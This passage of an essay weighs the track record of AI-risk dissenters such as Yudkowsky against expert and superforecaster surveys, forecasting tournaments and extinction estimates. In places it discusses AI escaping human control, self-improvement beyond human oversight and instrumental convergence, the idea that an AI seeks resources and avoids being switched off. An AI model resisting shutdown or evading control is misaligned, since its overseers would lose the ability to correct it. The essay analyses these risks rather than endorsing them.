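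Communities in which each scientist heard from only a few colleagues took longer to agree, but were more often right, than communities in which everyone saw everyone's results. When all results were shared, an early run of bad luck could lead the whole community to drop the new method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. With fewer connections, somebody was more likely to keep trying it.

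A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%. Ten clinics each try the new one on ten patients, and will drop it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover and all ten clinics drop it. If they don't, each clinic has a 26% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 650,000. The remaining clinics can keep testing the treatment, though two or three have probably dropped it by mistake.

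Zollman found that stubborn scientists, who start with strong opinions, can protect a community in the same way. But stubbornness and poor communication together can keep people disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that communicating less helps mainly when the better method is hard to identify. In the example, if the new treatment cured 70% of patients, pooled results would almost never mislead the clinics, and keeping the results separate would only slow everyone down.

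The scientists in Zollman's model always use the method they think is better, so the new one stays in use only if someone remains optimistic about it. But real researchers can test an idea they don't believe. A superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed said his colleagues often appoint a "red team" to argue against the group's conclusions.

Working on an unlikely idea can be the best use of a researcher's time because few others are doing it. Suppose a theory has a 95% chance of being right, and 99 people are working on it. If it is right, they have a 90% chance of solving the problem, and one more researcher would raise this to 90.1%, adding about 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of success. A rival theory has a 5% chance of being right, and nobody is working on it. If one researcher would have a 10% chance of solving the problem when the rival theory is right, working on it adds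 0.5 points, about five times as much. The new researcher should work on the rival theory and still tell anyone who asks that it is probably false.

Her choice still depends on her credence. If new evidence lowers the rival theory's chance from 5% to 0.5%, her work on it adds only 0.05 points, and she should join the other 99. This supports Yudkowsky's 2006 complaint about the scientist who admitted that a pet theory was probably wrong and carried on exactly as before.

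## The record of dissent on AI risk, 2000 to 2026

A modest person could have defended the Singularity Institute as a sensible bet on a theory that was probably false, but Yudkowsky believed much more than that. People who say he was right about AI may mean any of four claims. He argued that AI could become extremely capable within decades. He argued that alignment, the problem of making such AI reliably do what people want, deserved serious work when almost nobody was doing any. He also predicted how AI would develop, and in recent years he has argued that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone.

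These claims need separate evidence. Someone in 1935 who expected physicists to build atomic bombs, and urged governments to prepare for them, would have been right on both counts. They could still have been wrong to add that nuclear war would kill everyone by 1970.

### Capable machines within decades

The claim about AI's capabilities has held up well. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues would say AI surely won't manage soon. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

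Many leading AI researchers had thought such risks unlikely or distant. In 2008 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on AI's long-term future, and its members mostly doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves or escape human control. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped lead to modern AI, said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

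Academics had good reason to be cautious about AI predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. After several such disappointments, which researchers call "AI winters", academics learned to avoid speculation, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes. Anyone taking the outside view in 2000 would have seen half a century of AI predictions that came true late or not at all.

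Researchers were less dismissive when surveyed than their public silence suggested. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Some respondents had attended conferences on human-level AI and probably expected such machines sooner than their colleagues did. Even so, by then Yudkowsky disagreed with the field more about whether to worry than about when capable machines would arrive.

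AI Impacts, a research group, has since surveyed much larger samples of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast of 352 researchers in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022, 738 researchers gave 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, gave 2047. The 2022 forecast did not deserve much deference, since the date moved by 13 years in one year.

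Yudkowsky was right that AI could surpass humans within decades, but his own dates were less accurate than the experts'. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to do so between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

### The neglect of alignment

Yudkowsky was not worried about alignment at first. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as he understood it, the institute first set out to build superhuman AI itself, as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity. Yudkowsky concluded only in the next few years that the AI would be the main danger.

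In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky looked back on what he called the dark days before 2015, when plenty of people worked on making AI more capable and almost none worked on alignment. He asked whether he should have inferred that there was no useful alignment work to do. His theory of institutions implied that he shouldn't have, since academics had little to gain from studying a danger that might be decades away.

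A careful observer could have found some expert support even then. The 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Yudkowsky's proposal for Friendly AI. The 2008 panel was sceptical about loss of control but still wanted more research on how to prevent complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

Since then, most of the field has come to take AI risk more seriously. The share of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022 and 2023. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the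 Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Experts can be wrong together, so their agreement doesn't prove the early advocates were right. But the case for some alignment research never depended on a high probability of disaster. Suppose there was a 1% chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people, and a research programme costing $1 billion could have removed a hundredth of that risk. It would have saved 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is less than the best health charities usually spend to save a life.

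The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. If it removed only a millionth, each life saved would cost $12.5 million. Garfinkel's impression is that the technical work Yudkowsky did in the early 2000s has not been clearly useful to anyone building AI, though he says he hasn't read all of it closely. So Yudkowsky was right that the problem deserved attention, but there is much less evidence that his institute knew how to work on it. The institute's largest effect was probably to persuade other people to work on the problem.

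### Predictions about how AI would develop

Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky published an April 2022 essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose and should aim to "die with dignity". Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. He collected six examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence, and said he had picked ones that reflected badly on him.

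In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. Garfinkel's list also includes the 2001 forecast of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's institute planned a programming language, Flare, and its documentation said Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

A commenter objected that nobody should hold these two predictions against Yudkowsky, because his website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel answered that very few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it. This reply seems fair because the old prediction has the same form as the current one, though Yudkowsky was more than twenty years younger when he made it.

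In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program clever enough to rewrite itself, and the program improves so fast that it soon overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and the amount of knowledge an AI would need.

Hanson was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about what AI would require. The leading AI companies train their systems on enormous amounts of data, in some of the most expensive buildings ever constructed. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel adds that some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

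Events since 2022 have made another part of Yudkowsky's prediction, that AI would rapidly improve itself, look more plausible. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI will then improve too fast for people to understand or control. *The Attack Surface*, which drew on interviews with 25 researchers, concluded that self-improving AI can no longer safely be dismissed as hype. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to expect such an AI to come from a small team in a basement, but nobody yet knows how wrong he was about how fast it would improve.

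Two of Garfinkel's examples concern Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he gave AI roughly a 50% chance of destroying humanity. Garfinkel thinks his case still had large gaps then and relied heavily on AI making a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky later relied on a theorem showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximizing some quantity. He thought this suggested that advanced AI would pursue goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that almost any behaviour maximizes something, so the theorem alone is little help in predicting what an AI will do.

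Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky has admitted other mistakes, including expecting too little progress in AI. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he says that his friend John, who had defended the Bank of Japan, won money from him by betting that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected.

A complete record would include successes. Around the end of 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave 8%. AI won gold in 2025. Yudkowsky's figure was only twice Christiano's, so the result tells us little about which of them has better judgment. But few people had given it even a 16% chance.

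### How much the misses should count

Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this far too strong. He thought that most people with clean records had never said anything bold, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" to a new subject. He also feared a vicious circle in which people who publish their own impressions look worse than people who quietly report what everybody thinks, so readers defer to the second group, whose members are deferring to each other.

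We can check Ngo's point about bold claims with numbers. Suppose 5% of dissenters are good judges, whose long shots come true 20% of the time, while other dissenters' come true 2% of the time. A dissenter with one success has a 34% chance of being a good judge. Two later failures lower this only to 26%, because good judges' long shots usually fail too.

This defence works only for someone who presents long shots as long shots. Suppose a person gives 90% to each of two independent predictions and both fail. The chance of this is 1% for a well-calibrated person, but 25% for someone whose "90%" claims come true only half the time. Yudkowsky's misses are therefore weak evidence that his ideas are bad and much stronger evidence that he is too sure of them. Ngo largely agreed, and thought people should first correct for this overconfidence and then take the ideas seriously.

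The calculation also shows that a famous success proves little, since this dissenter was still more likely to be lucky than skilled. People remember the outsiders who warned about AI in 2000 because AI became important, and they have mostly forgotten those who warned about nanotechnology, although Yudkowsky was one of them. A fair count would start with everyone who said in 2000 that the experts were ignoring a coming catastrophe, but nobody seems to have made such a count. Garfinkel's list has the opposite bias because he looked for failures.

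Ngo and Shah then argued about whether exact probabilities matter. Ngo imagined a project based on ideas that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely to be correct and Ngo thinks are 10% likely. If a donor halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight, with the rest on Ngo's, the result is about 20%. Ngo argued that this is only twice his own estimate, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in funding research. Shah replied that the difference can be huge when people choose between causes. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If AI has a 50% chance of doing so, the pandemic work keeps half its value. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand, it keeps one ten-thousandth.

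Shah is right about choices between causes, and Ngo is right about many choices between research projects. This distinction matters for the whole dispute because some of the four claims need more precise beliefs than others. The difference between 5% and 50% matters to someone deciding whether to abandon everything else, but not to someone deciding whether alignment deserves work.

Garfinkel later said publicly that he should have defended his conclusion about deference more fully and explained how he chose his examples, and that he might have dropped the one about the theorem. But he still thought Yudkowsky was biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also still thought that being the first to take an idea seriously does not make someone the best judge of it, since that person may have seen further than others or may have accepted the idea on too little evidence.

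### What the tournament forecasters expected

Deferring to people with good forecasting records would have led to mistakes in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median AI expert gave 3%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

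By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions and published them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these questions were about how soon AI would reach certain scores or win certain medals. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
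| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. But the same kind of AI system did well on all four, so forecasters who misjudged one were likely to misjudge the rest, and the correct ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

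*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated AI progress. Experts have also underestimated it more recently. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A new model reached 33% on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed. Forecasts for 2025 in a different survey were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

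The tournament offers little evidence that the superforecasters are also wrong about extinction. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic about green technology. People who forecast well were no more or less worried about extinction than people who forecast badly.

### Will AI very probably kill everyone?

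The claim that AI will very probably kill everyone has far less expert support than the other three. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered a question about extinction or permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer was 16.2%, raised by a minority who gave very high figures.

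These numbers are rough. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice as high, even though loss of control is only one of the ways the outcome could happen. Most people seem to have no settled probability for such an event and make one up when asked.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The table compares these answers with the others, but the events are not identical, so only large differences between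 the rows are informative.

| When | Who answered | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | Human-level AI turns out extremely badly, for example extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% |
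| February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The panel's answers show why being right about capabilities doesn't settle the question of extinction. On these figures, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance should put the probability of catastrophe at 3.6%. If AI then advances so quickly that they raise the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the probability of catastrophe rises to 8.4%. They should be much more worried now that the dissenters have proved right about speed, but still far from certain that a catastrophe will happen.

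Some of the people best placed to judge the risk are more pessimistic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Christiano, long less alarmed than Yudkowsky, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years above 50% and has stopped saving for retirement, according to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026).

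Such figures can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an estimated 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. In 2025 he had given 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. But people who say the risk is negligible have no such data either, and a rough number at least lets others see how much they disagree.

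Yudkowsky and Soares made their full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They also argue that an AI much smarter than people would win any conflict with them, and that humanity would get no second attempt. The book became a bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, who is not an expert on AI, praised it. Among sympathetic critics, Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, complained that the argument still depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defends. MacAskill was disappointed for similar reasons. Garfinkel had found the same gap in Yudkowsky's earlier work.

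If AI improves gradually, researchers can practise on weaker systems, but how much this helps depends on whether what they learn carries over to stronger ones. Recent evidence is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe training older versions of the AI model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. By contrast, training them on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but did not help in separate audits.

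Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations. His team had hoped to explain fully how such models work internally, but this has proved difficult. They have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, although they don't yet trust these tools as a main safeguard.

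The two accounts are compatible, since one describes a method that carried over and the other describes what usually happens. Together they suggest that alignment is a real problem on which people can make progress, which supports those who wanted more work on it. They don't show that the problem is hopeless, as it would have to be for extinction to be nearly certain. They also can't show that current methods will work on an AI much smarter than its makers, because nobody has one to test.

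### Who the experts are

Lewis's method depends on choosing the right experts, and for AI risk there are at least four groups to choose from. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but most of them don't study the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they read the arguments, or people who find the arguments silly may not bother to read them.

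These researchers' answers also depend on the question. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 of them were asked an open question about what worried them most, existential threats were not the main answer. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that seem almost certain. Researchers' careers also depend on AI being welcome, yet in a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 40% disagreed that AI should advance as fast as possible and 29% agreed.

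Superforecasters have no such stake, and they have proven records. But they earned those records on questions that mostly closed within a year, where expecting little change is usually right. The same habit made their forecasts about AI less accurate.

Alignment researchers know the arguments best, but people who think the danger is small rarely join the field. If ten thousand people form estimates scattered around 5%, and only those above 20% change careers to work on the problem, the median in the new field will be above 20% whatever the truth is. A similar selection effect occurred at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. So the 25% estimate from leaders in AI safety needs some discount, though nobody knows how much.

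Company heads know what their unreleased systems can do, but they have reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk. Claims of enormous power attract investors, and The Attack Surface notes that the industry has often promised too much. Warnings of extinction, however, invite regulation and lawsuits. Hubinger's remark that his own employer has no plan is more credible than a general warning because it is embarrassing. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, he was also speaking against his company's financial interest, though a slowdown can benefit a company that is ahead.

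### What each method would have advised

In 2005 nobody had surveyed AI researchers about extinction. Someone following Lewis would have had to judge from the field's silence and its history of failed predictions, and would probably have thought dangerous AI unlikely within a few decades. They could still have supported a small research effort as a long shot. Yudkowsky gave the field's silence little weight, because researchers had little reason to look for the danger, and judged the arguments for himself. This worked better than copying the experts for deciding whether to worry. But the same method had led him in 2001 to expect superhuman AI by about 2010, a mistake he would have avoided by simply deferring to them.

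By 2017, Lewis's modesty and Yudkowsky's approach both supported more AI safety research. About half of the researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey wanted more of it, so a modest person could defer to them, and Lewis himself credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big win on AI. But a follower of Lewis would have started from the researchers' 5% estimate of the odds of disaster, while Yudkowsky's estimate had been about 50% for years.

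Today a follower of Lewis has to combine estimates of AI risk from groups that disagree widely, such as 0.38% from superforecasters, 5% from machine-learning researchers and 25% from leaders in AI safety. Weighting these groups at 60%, 30% and 10% gives about 4%, while weighting them at 10%, 20% and 70% gives about 19%. As with Lewis's estimate for God, the result depends on weights that no expert supplies. But no weighting gives more than 25%, and even 4% would justify far more caution than people in 2005 thought reasonable.

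Yudkowsky's method doesn't clearly lead to his conclusion. He advises people to follow the arguments and to give weight to those who have shown good judgement. Christiano and Ngo have studied his arguments for years and accept many of them, but neither came to share his near-certainty of disaster. In 2022 Christiano published a list of where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster, and Ngo gave Yudkowsky's overall picture a 15% to 20% chance of being right. If Christiano and Ngo have judgement as good as Anna Salamon's, Yudkowsky's reason for deferring to her should also make him less sure that everyone will die.
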